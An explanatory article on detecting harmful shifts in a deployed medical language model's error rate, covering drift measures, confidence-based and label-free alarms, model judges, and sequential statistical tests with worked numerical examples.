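# Monitoring a deployed language model when its users' questions change, with few human labels

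## What is monitored, and which changes matter

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text and writes replies to what users type. Hospitals, companies and public offices deploy these models as assistants, and people act on their answers. Before an assistant is deployed, somebody tests it on a set of questions and decides that it makes few enough mistakes to be used. Monitoring means checking, after deployment, whether the assistant still makes as few mistakes as it did when it was approved.

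A deployed assistant can get worse without anyone changing it, because its users' questions change as new users arrive and existing users attempt harder tasks. Checking every answer would make the decline easy to spot, but a competent check takes a person's time, so most conversations go unchecked. The statistical problem is to detect harmful changes quickly, with few false alarms, from many unchecked conversations and a small number of checked ones.

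### An assistant that goes from 20% to 29%

Take an invented assistant that answers medical questions, each of which has a right answer. In the tests before release it got 20% of them wrong, and the hospital that runs it accepted this. (A real hospital might well want less; the round number keeps the arithmetic simple.)

Every answer gets a *loss*, a score from 0 to 1 where 1 is worst. Here a wrong answer scores 1 and a right one 0, though a long answer that is partly right could score something in between. The *risk* is the expected loss over the questions that people are asking at a given time. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, write it as

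Rₜ = E[ℓ(f(xₜ), yₜ)]

where xₜ is a question that arrives at time step t, f(xₜ) is the assistant's answer, yₜ is the correct answer and ℓ is the loss. For the medical assistant the risk is simply its error rate. The *nominal risk*, R₀, is the risk under the conditions in which the hospital approved the assistant: 20%. The *tolerance* is how far the risk may rise above that before anybody wants an alarm. The hospital sets it at 5 percentage points, so trouble begins above 25%.

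The hospital cannot observe the risk directly, but it can collect *labels*, which are trusted verdicts on single answers from a physician or an answer key. Where a label is missing, a *predictor*, meaning any model whose output stands in for the label, can supply a guess. A predictor that is a language model grading answers is called a *judge*.

Now suppose that 30% of the questions start to come from a field in which the assistant errs half the time. The other 70% are the same sort of question as before. The new error rate is

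0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.14 + 0.15 = 0.29

or 29%, which is 4 points past what the hospital tolerates. The assistant is exactly as good at the old questions as it ever was, and it would have been just as bad at the new ones on its first day. By the same sum, the error rate passes 25% once more than a sixth of the questions come from the weak field.

A model could plausibly get half its answers wrong in one field, and an average over all fields would hide this. In *When Cases Get Rare*, a 2026 benchmark of clinical questions that standard guidelines do not settle, GPT-5.2 answered 72.7% correctly in obstetrics and gynaecology and 23.5% in neurology. All the models' neurology scores are multiples of one seventeenth, so that field probably had very few questions, and the exact figure deserves little weight. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), which simulates whole consultations, results often varied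 at least as much between specialties as between families of models.

### Five things that can change

Five things can change the assistant's measured error rate, and they require different repairs. Users can change the wording or difficulty of their questions. They can ask about other subjects. The correct answers can change, as when a medical society revises its guidance. Someone can update the assistant. And the judge can change. Only an update to the assistant changes the model that answers. A new judge changes the measured error rate but not the risk, since patients get the same answers as before.

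Rewording a question often has very little effect on accuracy. Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, rewrote questions to a system that searches a table of cancer trials. Using lower case, brand names or abbreviations changed its accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.3 percentage points. A typing error in a clinical term lowered accuracy by 5.9 points, which would use up the medical assistant's whole tolerance if every user made one. Whether a question sounds hopeful or doubtful can also matter. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) tested eight models on 6,614 pairs of patient questions, with the same trial abstracts as evidence. Pairs with one hopeful and one doubtful wording led to contradictory conclusions more often than pairs with the same slant. At least one of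 two contradictory conclusions must be wrong, so a change in how patients phrase their questions can change the risk.

Difficulty has a larger effect. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026), a model filled in clinical registries from patient records at two academic medical centres. It correctly answered 96.1% of simple yes-or-no questions and 62.0% of the questions that took the most clinical reasoning. The overall accuracy of such an assistant would fall if users asked a larger share of hard questions, even if the subjects stayed the same.

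It helps to use *prompt shift* only for changes in the wording or difficulty of prompts (the text users type) within a subject, and *domain shift* for changes in the subjects themselves. Published papers use these terms more loosely. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses "natural prompt distribution shift" for any measurable change from the prompts in a model's fine-tuning data. It compares months, groups of users and regions, so wording and subject change together. Zhang and colleagues caption an experiment "prompt shifts" when a medical model starts to receive questions from another domain.

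The correct answers change more slowly, but they do change. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) examined the systematic reviews of Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials. Of 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, 512, or one in three, got a different verdict at some point. In 2011, for example, there was insufficient evidence that long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children, but by 2019 the evidence supported a small benefit. An assistant that kept giving the 2011 answer would have become wrong even though neither the assistant nor the question had changed. The one-in-three figure overstates the pace of change, since it spans more than two decades and leaves out 12,122 reviews that Cochrane never updated.

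Showing the assistant the new guidance helps, but the assistant can still fail to incorporate it fully. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models both the old recommendation and the revised guideline for 1,709 revisions. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was clinically correct in 91.6% of cases and fully incorporated the revision in 77.9%. Revised guidance also makes old labels unreliable. If the hospital keeps grading against last year's answer key, it will mark an assistant's outdated answers as correct.

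A hospital that rents the model behind its assistant may not know when the vendor changes it, as Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review by Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), cites a test in which researchers gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions several months apart, and 25.5% of its answers changed. The new answers were not necessarily worse, and some might have varied from one day to the next anyway.

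The judge is also a model, so updates can affect it too. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends that hospitals track a judge's version, watch it for drift and revalidate it at intervals. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026), which describes language models that label online content, gives three separate reasons for such re-checks: the policy, the content and the labelling model can each change. All three apply to a medical judge, with medical guidelines in place of the policy.

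### Harmless and harmful shifts

A *harmful shift* is a change that raises the risk above the nominal risk by more than the tolerance. A change in traffic need not be harmful. Suppose the new 30% of questions came from a field where the assistant errs 20% of the time, as it does elsewhere. The traffic would look as different as in the harmful case, but the error rate would stay at 20%. If the assistant erred only 10% of the time in the new field, the overall rate would fall to 17%.

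How drastic a change looks is a poor guide to how much it harms a model. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits and then tested it on distorted ones. Moving the digit within the frame did the most harm, though it seems the mildest distortion to a human eye, and some distortions that look worse were benign.

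"Harmless" here describes the average, which can hide harm to individual users. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), four models answered questions about tissue slides, and paraphrasing the questions made no detectable difference to accuracy. Yet 8–23% of the answers changed. Gains and losses cancelled out in the average, but a patient whose diagnosis changed from right to wrong would still be worse off. The average also hides a problem in the medical example if only 10% of the questions come from the weak field. The overall error rate is then 23%, which is within tolerance, but half the people who ask about that field get a wrong answer.

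### What an alarm costs, and what silence costs

A *false alarm* is an alarm raised while the risk is still within tolerance. It can be expensive, because an alarm may lead to retraining or replacing the model, and the hospital may have to switch the assistant off in the meantime. A monitor should therefore come with a stated limit on the probability that it ever raises a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that repeating an ordinary significance test after every batch of data pushes this probability above the limit.

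At 1,000 questions a day, missing the rise in error rate from 20% to 29% means 90 extra wrong answers go unnoticed daily, and the assistant may give little sign of the change. The registry model had instructions to abstain when unsure, but even in the category where it abstained most, it did so on only 4.9% of questions.

A monitor can also detect a harmful shift late. The *time to alarm* is the number of time steps until the monitor signals the shift, and the model gives more wrong answers with each step. Under a stricter limit on false alarms, the monitor needs more evidence before it signals, so it takes longer. Larger shifts are detected sooner. For example, the expected delay of the detection method in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) shrinks as the rise in loss grows.

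Some delay also comes from tracking the *running risk*, the average of the risks at all time steps since monitoring began, as Zhang and colleagues do, and Podkopaev and Ramdas did before them. If the medical assistant runs for 200 steps at a 20% error rate and then jumps to 29%, the running risk passes 25% only after another 250 steps, even if every error rate is known exactly, because the early steps keep the average down. The advantage is that a brief rise in errors does not set off the alarm.

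### Why labels are scarce

In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) timed physicians as they rated answers to real patients' questions. Rating an answer as a whole took 239 seconds on average, and rating it sentence by sentence took 460. At the faster pace, labelling all of a day's 1,000 answers would take about 66 hours of physician time. The physicians also disagreed on some ratings. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.74 on whether an answer was correct, but only 0.24 on whether it told the patient about risks.

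Model judges are much faster and cheaper than human experts. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, the main judge made about 7,300 judgements an hour on a single graphics processor, enough to grade about 400 answers at 18 judgements each. For the same project, physicians spent about 80 hours writing and reviewing 80 test cases, at a cost of 860,000 yen, while all the calls to commercial models cost 60 dollars. The physicians had the harder job, so the figures are not directly comparable, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

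Users can supply labels by rating replies, but they may rate very few. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant built into the health records of an academic medical centre, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Of 74,729 interactions, 1,196 (1.6%) received a rating. Nurses gave ratings far more readily than resident physicians, who used the assistant often but seldom rated it. Ratings also record whether the user accepted the answer, which can differ from whether it was correct. A clinician can reject a correct answer for its style or accept a wrong one that reads well.

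### What counts as getting worse

Kellogg and colleagues dispute the idea that language models degrade the way older medical software does. A model that predicts sepsis is trained on patients from particular hospitals and always fits them a little too closely. It gets worse when the patients change, so hospitals have sensibly designed their monitoring to detect that decline. A general language model was not trained for one task or one population. Most clinical work is probably outside its training data anyway, so a change in the patients is no particular reason to expect it to get worse.

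This is a good argument against assuming decline, but a weaker one against measuring it. Defining risk requires a loss and a set of conditions that somebody has declared normal, and doesn't depend on the model's training data. A hospital can declare one month's mix of questions, with its 20% error rate, to be the baseline. Choosing a baseline is harder for an assistant that drafts letters, writes code and explains tax forms, because no mix of tasks is clearly the normal one. Its risk may also rise because people have come to trust it with harder work. Even the medical assistant with a 29% error rate has lost no skill, but its users get more wrong answers, and risk measures that increase whatever the cause.

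The hospital orders the steps mostly by how much effort each takes. It first reads the unlabelled traffic, which takes almost no effort and can reveal that the questions have changed, though seldom whether the change does harm. Detecting harm requires human labels, so the hospital next sets an alarm on those labels with a known rate of false alarms. Because labels are few, it then adds an automated judge's predictions to get more information from each label, and chooses which conversations a physician should spend four minutes reviewing. Finally, it has to check the judge, because a rise from 20% to 29% in the judge's figures could come from the judge's errors rather than a real change.

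## What unlabelled conversations can and cannot show

Software can usually identify the new questions among the medical assistant's roughly 30,000 conversations a month, but it cannot directly observe whether the answers are right. Every method of estimating this without labels relies on an assumption about how the assistant behaves when it is wrong. That assumption may well fail in an unfamiliar subject, where the hospital most needs the estimate.

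### Measuring how far the questions have moved

Two patients can ask the same thing in different words, so counting words is a poor way to compare two months of questions. A common alternative is to compare *embeddings*, which are long lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each question becomes a point in a space with many dimensions, and a month of questions becomes a cloud of points. *Drift* is the difference between two such clouds.

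MAUVE is a drift measure from 2021, designed to compare machine-written text with human text. It sorts the points from both months into clusters and records what share of each month's questions falls into each cluster. Call the old month's shares P and the new month's Q. MAUVE then mixes them in every proportion, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q with λ between 0 and 1, and computes how far P and Q each diverge from the mixture:

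KL(P‖R) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

Here pᵢ and rᵢ are the shares in cluster i, and the formula for Q is the same. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical. As λ varies, the two rescaled divergences trace a curve, and the score is the area under it. The score is 1 when the months match and near 0 when they have almost nothing in common.

Suppose the medical assistant's new field forms its own cluster, which was empty last month and now holds 30% of the questions, while the other 70% are spread as before. An equal mixture of the two months has 15% of its questions in that cluster. The old month's divergence from the mixture is ln(1/0.85), or about 0.16, and the new month's is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.85) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.15), or about 0.07. This calculation doesn't use the assistant's answers, so MAUVE gives the same score whether the assistant errs 50%, 20%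 or 10% of the time in the new field, though only the 50% rate is harmful.

Seegmiller and Preum applied MAUVE to WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's models that users shared in return for free access between April 2023 and May 2024. They kept the opening prompts of 479,000 English conversations and divided them by time into twelve successive periods, by user into groups based on how early people joined and how much they wrote, and by location into nine cities and regions. This gave 192 settings, each pairing prompts that a model might have been trained on with different prompts that it might receive later.

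They then tested whether the drift affected the quality of models' answers. They fine-tuned (further trained) 81 existing models on prompts from one side of each split, and compared each with an "oracle", a model fine-tuned on prompts like the new ones. Both models answered the same 100 new prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better answer or declared a tie.

| Split | Settings | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
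|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random samples | 72 | 0.96 | – | – | – |

The paper's summary describes large performance drops and a "73% average loss". The 73% is the share of comparisons that the models lost, averaged over the settings, not a fall in accuracy. A general practitioner might lose most comparisons with a cardiologist on heart questions and still answer as many of them correctly as before. In the comparisons over time, the models lost 44% and won 37%, so the oracle's lead was only about 7 points.

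The amount of drift also did not show which shifts did more harm. User groups drifted least, yet their models lost 87% of comparisons, while the models facing later prompts lost 44%, although those prompts had drifted somewhat more. The experiment's design explains part of this difference. The oracle for a later period learned from all the periods up to that point, so it shared much of its training data with the model it was compared with. The oracle for a user group learned only from that group. Comparing user groups with places is fairer, because the oracles for both learned only from the target population. Their MAUVE scores were far apart, at 0.61 and 0.05, but their loss rates were almost the same. Both rates may be close to the maximum for this kind of comparison, but a hospital that ranked the two shifts by their MAUVE scores would still have been misled.

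Drift was more informative within a single kind of split. Both drift and losses grew as the gap between training and use lengthened. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar for two distant places, with a score of 0.54, and a model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of comparisons on California's instead of the usual 88%. If the medical assistant's score falls month after month, the hospital has a reason to investigate, but no particular score corresponds to a 25% error rate.

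The results depend on the measure too. Seegmiller and Preum also used perplexity, which is high when a model trained on the old prompts predicts the new ones badly. Different user groups looked slightly more alike by that measure than random samples did. Seegmiller and Preum suspect the models' original training had included so much text that few prompts were hard to predict. A hospital should therefore first compute its chosen measure on random splits of its own traffic, to learn what values it gives when nothing has changed.

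The most useful result may be a short list of prompts for someone to read. To see what had changed, Seegmiller and Preum sampled from the tenth of new prompts that least resembled the old ones and compared them with typical old prompts, 90 pairs in all. Later prompts tended to be longer and to give detailed instructions on format, and heavy users often sent the same template repeatedly. One prompt from Paris was in French, although the data was supposed to be in English. At the hospital, the same procedure would probably put questions from the new field near the top of the list, and anyone who read twenty of them could identify the field.

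### Estimating accuracy from the answers

A drift measure ignores some of the information in the answers, including how confident the assistant was. A model's *confidence* is the probability it assigns to its own answer being right. Software can compute this from the model's internal word probabilities or prompt the model to state a number. Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. If the assistant were calibrated, labels would be almost unnecessary, because its error rate would equal one minus its average confidence.

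If the medical assistant's confidence averages 80% on the old questions and 50% in the weak field, the overall average is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.71. The estimated error rate is then 29%, which matches the true rate. But if its confidence in the weak field also averages 80%, the estimate stays at 20% while 29% of the answers patients get are wrong. Collecting more conversations would reduce the random error in the estimate but would not close this 9-point gap.

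Real models fall somewhere between these cases. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that the confidence two models reported with their answers helped separate right answers from wrong ones. But rewording the request without changing its meaning shifted the numbers enough to change decisions that depended on a threshold. In monitoring, a minor edit to the assistant's instructions could therefore cause an apparent change in accuracy.

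Another approach is to ask the assistant the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence* found agreement a poor substitute for reported confidence, because separate attempts often repeated the same mistake. But in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), agreement tracked accuracy across 36 combinations of model and dataset. Both findings can be true, because a model whose answers vary more on one dataset than on another probably also makes more errors on it, even if it repeats many of those errors every time. The second finding is more relevant to monitoring, which concerns averages, and it is also more encouraging. However, the trend may not hold in a particular new medical field, and the method assumes that its unlabelled calibration questions are independent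 draws from the same distribution, which a domain shift changes.

A second model can sometimes catch errors that the first makes with confidence. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) used a second model to measure how improbable the words of each answer were. They scored the method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the second model's measure scored 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. At 0.73, the right answer still looks more suspicious in about a quarter of pairs.

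Checks of this kind work best when models make different mistakes, but models often make the same ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not show which one. The problem may be worse with better models, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models shared more of their errors when both were accurate. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

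*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. Its method uses only the pattern of agreement between models to estimate how far to trust each one. It alternates between guessing the right answers from a weighted vote and revising the weights according to how often each model matches those guesses. With nine small models and 1,560 questions, the resulting vote did about as well as one with weights fitted to real labels, and better than the best single model. So patterns of agreement can reveal which models are reliable, at least on a fixed benchmark. But monitoring also requires knowing how accurate a model is, and if all nine models shared a misconception about the new field, the method would count their agreement as evidence that they were right.

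The hospital might try only to find the fields in which the assistant does worst, without estimating an error rate. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, tested this on two tasks: spotting offensive tweets from 15 American cities, and judging the sentiment of Amazon reviews in 15 product categories. They gave an error predictor examples of a classifier's answers in one city or category, labelled right or wrong. The predictor then predicted the classifier's errors in the other cities or categories, which the researchers ranked by the share of predicted errors. They compared this ranking with the true one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

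| Method | Tweets, by city | Reviews, by category |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B as error predictor | 0.635 | −0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as error predictor | 0.625 | 0.392 |
| GPT-4o-mini as error predictor | 0.527 | −0.086 |
| Average confidence of GPT-4o-mini | 0.253 | 0.157 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.042 | 0.302 |

The best predictor for tweets was useless for reviews, and nobody could have known this without labels. Rammouz and colleagues identify two conditions for a reliable ranking. First, the true accuracies must differ enough. Their standard deviation was 2.8 percentage points across cities but only 1.5 across product categories, where small estimation errors were enough to change the order. When the researchers artificially widened the gaps, the correlation rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. The medical assistant easily meets this condition, since its error rate is 30 points higher in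 the weak field than elsewhere. Second, the predicted errors must resemble the real ones, which takes labels to confirm. Even a perfect ranking would not show whether the overall error rate had passed 25%.

### Alarms that need no new labels

Two groups have built alarms that need no labels after deployment and have a mathematical limit on false alarms. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts a rule from Podkopaev and Ramdas, whose monitor does need labels. Their rule raises an alarm when a lower bound on the running risk exceeds an upper bound on the nominal risk plus the tolerance. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues replaced the missing labels with a *proxy*, a number that software can compute for every answer and that tends to be higher when the answer is wrong.

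Their proxy is a second model, trained to predict the first model's error from the input. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, use something simpler, one minus the probability that the model gives to its preferred answer. In both methods the monitor flags an answer when the proxy exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set on labelled examples from before deployment. Amoukou and colleagues try many thresholds, discard those for which too many flags (20% in their experiments) are false, and keep the one that catches the most errors. Schirmer and colleagues choose the threshold with the highest F1 score,

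F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP)

where TP counts the errors that the monitor flags, FN the errors it misses and FP the right answers it flags.

The proxy may be quite inaccurate, so the methods do not treat the share of flagged answers as the error rate. For right-or-wrong questions they start from an identity:

P(wrong) = P(flagged) − P(flagged and right) + P(not flagged and wrong)

The hospital can count the flagged answers, but it needs labels for the other two terms. The last term cannot be negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound. For the middle term, the monitor substitutes the share of false flags among the labelled examples from before deployment:

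running risk ≥ average share flagged since deployment − share of false flags before deployment

A confidence sequence accounts for sampling error in the share of conversations flagged. It is a series of bounds, one for each point in time, that all hold together with a stated probability.

The substitution is safe if false flags have not become more common, which Amoukou and colleagues assume on average over the time since deployment. Schirmer and colleagues noticed that a weaker assumption is enough. False flags may increase by up to the share of errors that the monitor misses, because the bound left those errors out. Checking either assumption requires labels from the new traffic to show which of the flagged answers were right.

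An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong with the medical assistant. Before the shift, the monitor flags 20% of all answers, made up of 17% that are wrong and 3% that are right. It misses another 3% that are wrong, so the error rate is also 20%. Subtracting the 3% flagged by mistake from the 20% flagged gives a lower bound of 17% on the error rate, and the alarm sounds only if this bound exceeds 25%. After the shift, 30% of the questions come from a new field. We ignore sampling error and assume the shift begins on the first day of monitoring, so that earlier steps do not dilute the average.

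| In the new field, the assistant is | Flagged there | Flagged overall | Lower bound | True error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uncertain and wrong half the time | 50% | 29% | 26% | 29% | correct alarm |
| confident and wrong half the time | 20% | 20% | 17% | 29% | no alarm |
| uncertain and wrong 20% of the time | 60% | 32% | 29% | 20% | false alarm |

When the assistant is confidently wrong, the monitor's figures are the same as before the shift, and no amount of further traffic will trigger the alarm. The lower bound of 17% is still correct, since the actual error rate is 29%, and the assumption about false flags still holds. But the guarantee only limits false alarms, so a monitor can satisfy it while missing every confident error. The assumption fails when the assistant handles unfamiliar questions well but with low confidence. Right answers are then flagged, and the monitor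 reports harm where there is none. From the flags alone, the hospital would think this harmless shift slightly worse than the harmful one in the first row.

Amoukou and colleagues checked their assumption on labelled data, and it held about half the time. When it failed, the excess of false flags was usually below one percentage point, which would seldom matter with a tolerance of 5. Schirmer and colleagues found that their weaker assumption held in most of their tests on images. Those tests mainly involved models that keep adjusting to new data, and for these the monitor recalculates its threshold after each adjustment. The weaker assumption failed throughout one test, in which a model that did not adjust was given heavily distorted images. This exception is a concern for the hospital because an ordinary assistant does not change between updates either.

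These alarms can work well under favourable conditions. Schirmer and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm within 25 batches of 32 images when the images were severely distorted, and it raised no false alarms on undistorted ones. It also caught models that had broken down and put every image in the same class. For some ways of adjusting the model, however, confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones, and the monitor missed severe shifts until the researchers chose another proxy. A popular score for recognising unfamiliar inputs gave looser bounds than plain uncertainty did. They explain that the score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, whereas a monitor has to separate right answers from wrong ones. Drift measures have the same weakness.

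Amoukou and colleagues ran a large test on American census data. They trained models on one state's 2014 records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied them to other states and years. The monitor caught 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 observations after they began, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors without a threshold caught 1%. They also tried Detectron, an older method that trains a second classifier to agree with the first on old data and disagree with it on new data. On health survey data, Detectron caught 98% of harmful shifts and their own method caught 74%, but 60% of Detectron's alarms were false, compared with 4% for their method. A second classifier can often be trained to disagree with the first even when the first is right.

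A language model raises two further difficulties. First, the simple bound works only for answers that are either right or wrong. For a loss between 0 and 1, Schirmer and colleagues must choose a level τ above which a loss counts as high, and multiply the whole bound by τ. If τ is 0.5, the 26% in the table's first row becomes 13%, far too low to trigger an alarm. They avoid this by tracking the share of answers with a high loss instead of the average loss, so the alarm no longer tracks the risk itself. Second, an image classifier gives a probability for each possible class, but a chatbot that writes a paragraph has no such list. The hospital would need a substitute such as reported confidence, which can change with the wording of the request. Neither group tested its alarm on conversations. Zhang and colleagues add that unsupervised monitors usually need many samples, though for a busy assistant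 this is a smaller problem than the others.

### One hundred turns of steady wrong answers

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested several label-free signals on language models in long conversations. Each conversation had 100 turns. At every turn the user reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked about the current state, such as how many crates were left. A program computed the exact answer, so Şenol could compare the signals with the models' true accuracy.

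GPT-4o-mini answered 61% of questions correctly in the first five turns and 8% in the last twenty. Over the same period its *stability*, the similarity in wording between repeated attempts at the same reply, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Its *coherence*, which is high when successive steps of reasoning do not contradict each other, fell from 0.54 to 0.47. Agreement between the final answers of repeated attempts fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but mostly after accuracy was already low. Between turns 6 and 15, agreement rose while accuracy halved.

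The model probably loses track of the stock at some point and then reasons from the wrong figure. Its later answers follow sensibly from that figure, and repeated attempts make similar mistakes because they start from the same transcript, so a dashboard of these signals would have looked reassuring throughout.

Accuracy collapsed even in conversations whose questions never became harder, so a measure of drift in the questions would have detected little. In those conversations, accuracy after turn 20 was 10–14% across the three models tested, but 82–86% when each model received a correct summary of the current state instead of the full transcript. GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than the assistants of late 2026, and the tasks were all arithmetic and record-keeping, so the size of the collapse is weak evidence of how a current medical assistant would perform. Şenol also had complete data on repeated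 attempts only for GPT-4o-mini. Still, the result shows that a model's answers can become more uniform while nearly all of them are wrong.

Part of the difficulty is that one conversation contains little evidence, even for someone who knows which answers are right. Şenol derives the smallest fall in accuracy, δ, that a simple test can reliably detect from the last W turns of m conversations:

δ ≥ (z₁₋α σ₀ + z_β σ₁) / √(mW)

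Here α is the permitted probability of a false alarm, β is the desired probability of detection, and the z terms are the matching points on the normal curve. σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong result before and after the fall. If an assistant starts at 80% accuracy, the window is 20 turns, α is 5% and β is 80%, the smallest detectable fall is 24 percentage points in one conversation and 10 in six pooled conversations. Checking at every turn from 34 to 100 raises these figures to 38 and 15 points, because each extra check is another chance of a false alarm. Under those conditions, detecting the medical assistant's 9-point fall would take about 18 pooled conversations, with a correct verdict on all 360 answers in the window.

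## Raising an alarm from human labels alone

Physicians' labels measure the assistant's errors directly, including the confident ones. But an error rate estimated from a small sample is noisy, and the hospital will keep checking it for as long as it runs the assistant. It needs a rule that can distinguish a real rise from chance variation, even after a thousand checks.

Podkopaev and Ramdas devised such a rule, which Zhang and colleagues call *supervised risk monitoring*. Amoukou and colleagues adapted it by replacing the real labels with their proxy.

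### The alarm rule

The hospital first chooses a loss with a fixed maximum. Without a maximum, a few unseen answers could completely change the average, and no sample could rule that out. The hospital can choose any scores up to the maximum, for example 1 for a dangerous mistake and 0.2 for a trivial one.

Next it estimates the nominal risk from n₀ answers that physicians labelled before release. If 20% of them were wrong, the true rate could still be somewhat higher, so the hospital adds a margin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, gives the upper bound

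U₀ = R̂₀ + √( ln(1/δ₀) / 2n₀ )

where R̂₀ is the observed error rate and δ₀ is the accepted probability that the true nominal risk lies above U₀.

After release, physicians label one or more answers at each time step, and software computes a lower bound Lₜ on the running risk R̄ₜ. With ε for the tolerance, the monitor raises an alarm at the first step where

Lₜ > U₀ + ε

Labels can arrive late or in batches. That delays the alarm but doesn't make it less trustworthy. In the language of statistics, the monitor tests two hypotheses:

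H₀: R̄ₜ ≤ R₀ + ε at every step t

H₁: R̄ₜ > R₀ + ε at some step t

If H₀ is true and both bounds are correct, then Lₜ ≤ R̄ₜ ≤ R₀ + ε ≤ U₀ + ε, so there is no alarm. A false alarm therefore requires at least one wrong bound. If δ₁ is the probability that the lower bound is ever too high, the probability of a false alarm is at most δ₀ + δ₁. A hospital that accepts 5% in total can allow 2.5% for each bound, and Podkopaev and Ramdas usually split the total equally. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues allow 5% for the nominal risk and 20% for the running risk. A false alarm probability of up to 25% is acceptable in an experiment, but probably too high where an alarm can mean switching the assistant off.

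The argument holds however the questions change, but only if the labelled answers are a fair sample. Clinical data can easily violate this condition. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. If clinicians arrange extra follow-up for the patients it flags, fewer of them return, and some of its correct warnings look wrong. A physician who grades the text of an answer avoids this problem. But if physicians graded only the answers that drew complaints, the monitor would overestimate the error rate.

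### Why an ordinary test fails when repeated

The textbook lower bound for an average is the sample average minus a multiple of σ̂/√t, where σ̂ is the sample standard deviation and t is the sample size. It is meant to be computed only once. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested it on simulated coin flips that came up heads 60% of the time, using a bound that should exceed 60% in 10% of samples. The bound met this standard when they computed it once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. When they recomputed it as flips accumulated, up to 1,000, the share of runs in which it had exceeded 60% at least once soon passed 10%.

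Suppose, as a simpler case, that the assistant's risk is exactly at the limit and the hospital tests a fresh batch of labels every day at the 5% level. The probability of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If the hospital instead tests all the labels collected so far, the probability rises more slowly, because each day's test shares most of its labels with the previous day's. It still approaches 100% if monitoring continues indefinitely. A false alarm is much less likely for an assistant whose risk is well below the limit, but the hospital can't know in advance that the risk is that low.

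One repair is to divide the false-alarm budget among the looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried halving the share at each look and, separately, making the share at look i proportional to 1/i². With a total budget of 5%, the thirtieth look is allowed a false-alarm probability of about one in 20 billion under the halving scheme and one in 30,000 under the 1/i² scheme. The halving scheme was so strict that the bound stopped tightening as data came in. Under the 1/i² scheme the bound did tighten, but it stayed looser than one designed for continuous monitoring, because dividing the budget ignores the overlap between successive tests.

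### Bounds that hold at every step

A confidence sequence solves the problem by making one promise about all the looks together. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) puts the difference in the position of the words "for all t":

Ordinary bound: for all t, P(Lₜ ≤ R̄ₜ) ≥ 1 − δ

Confidence sequence: P(for all t, Lₜ ≤ R̄ₜ) ≥ 1 − δ

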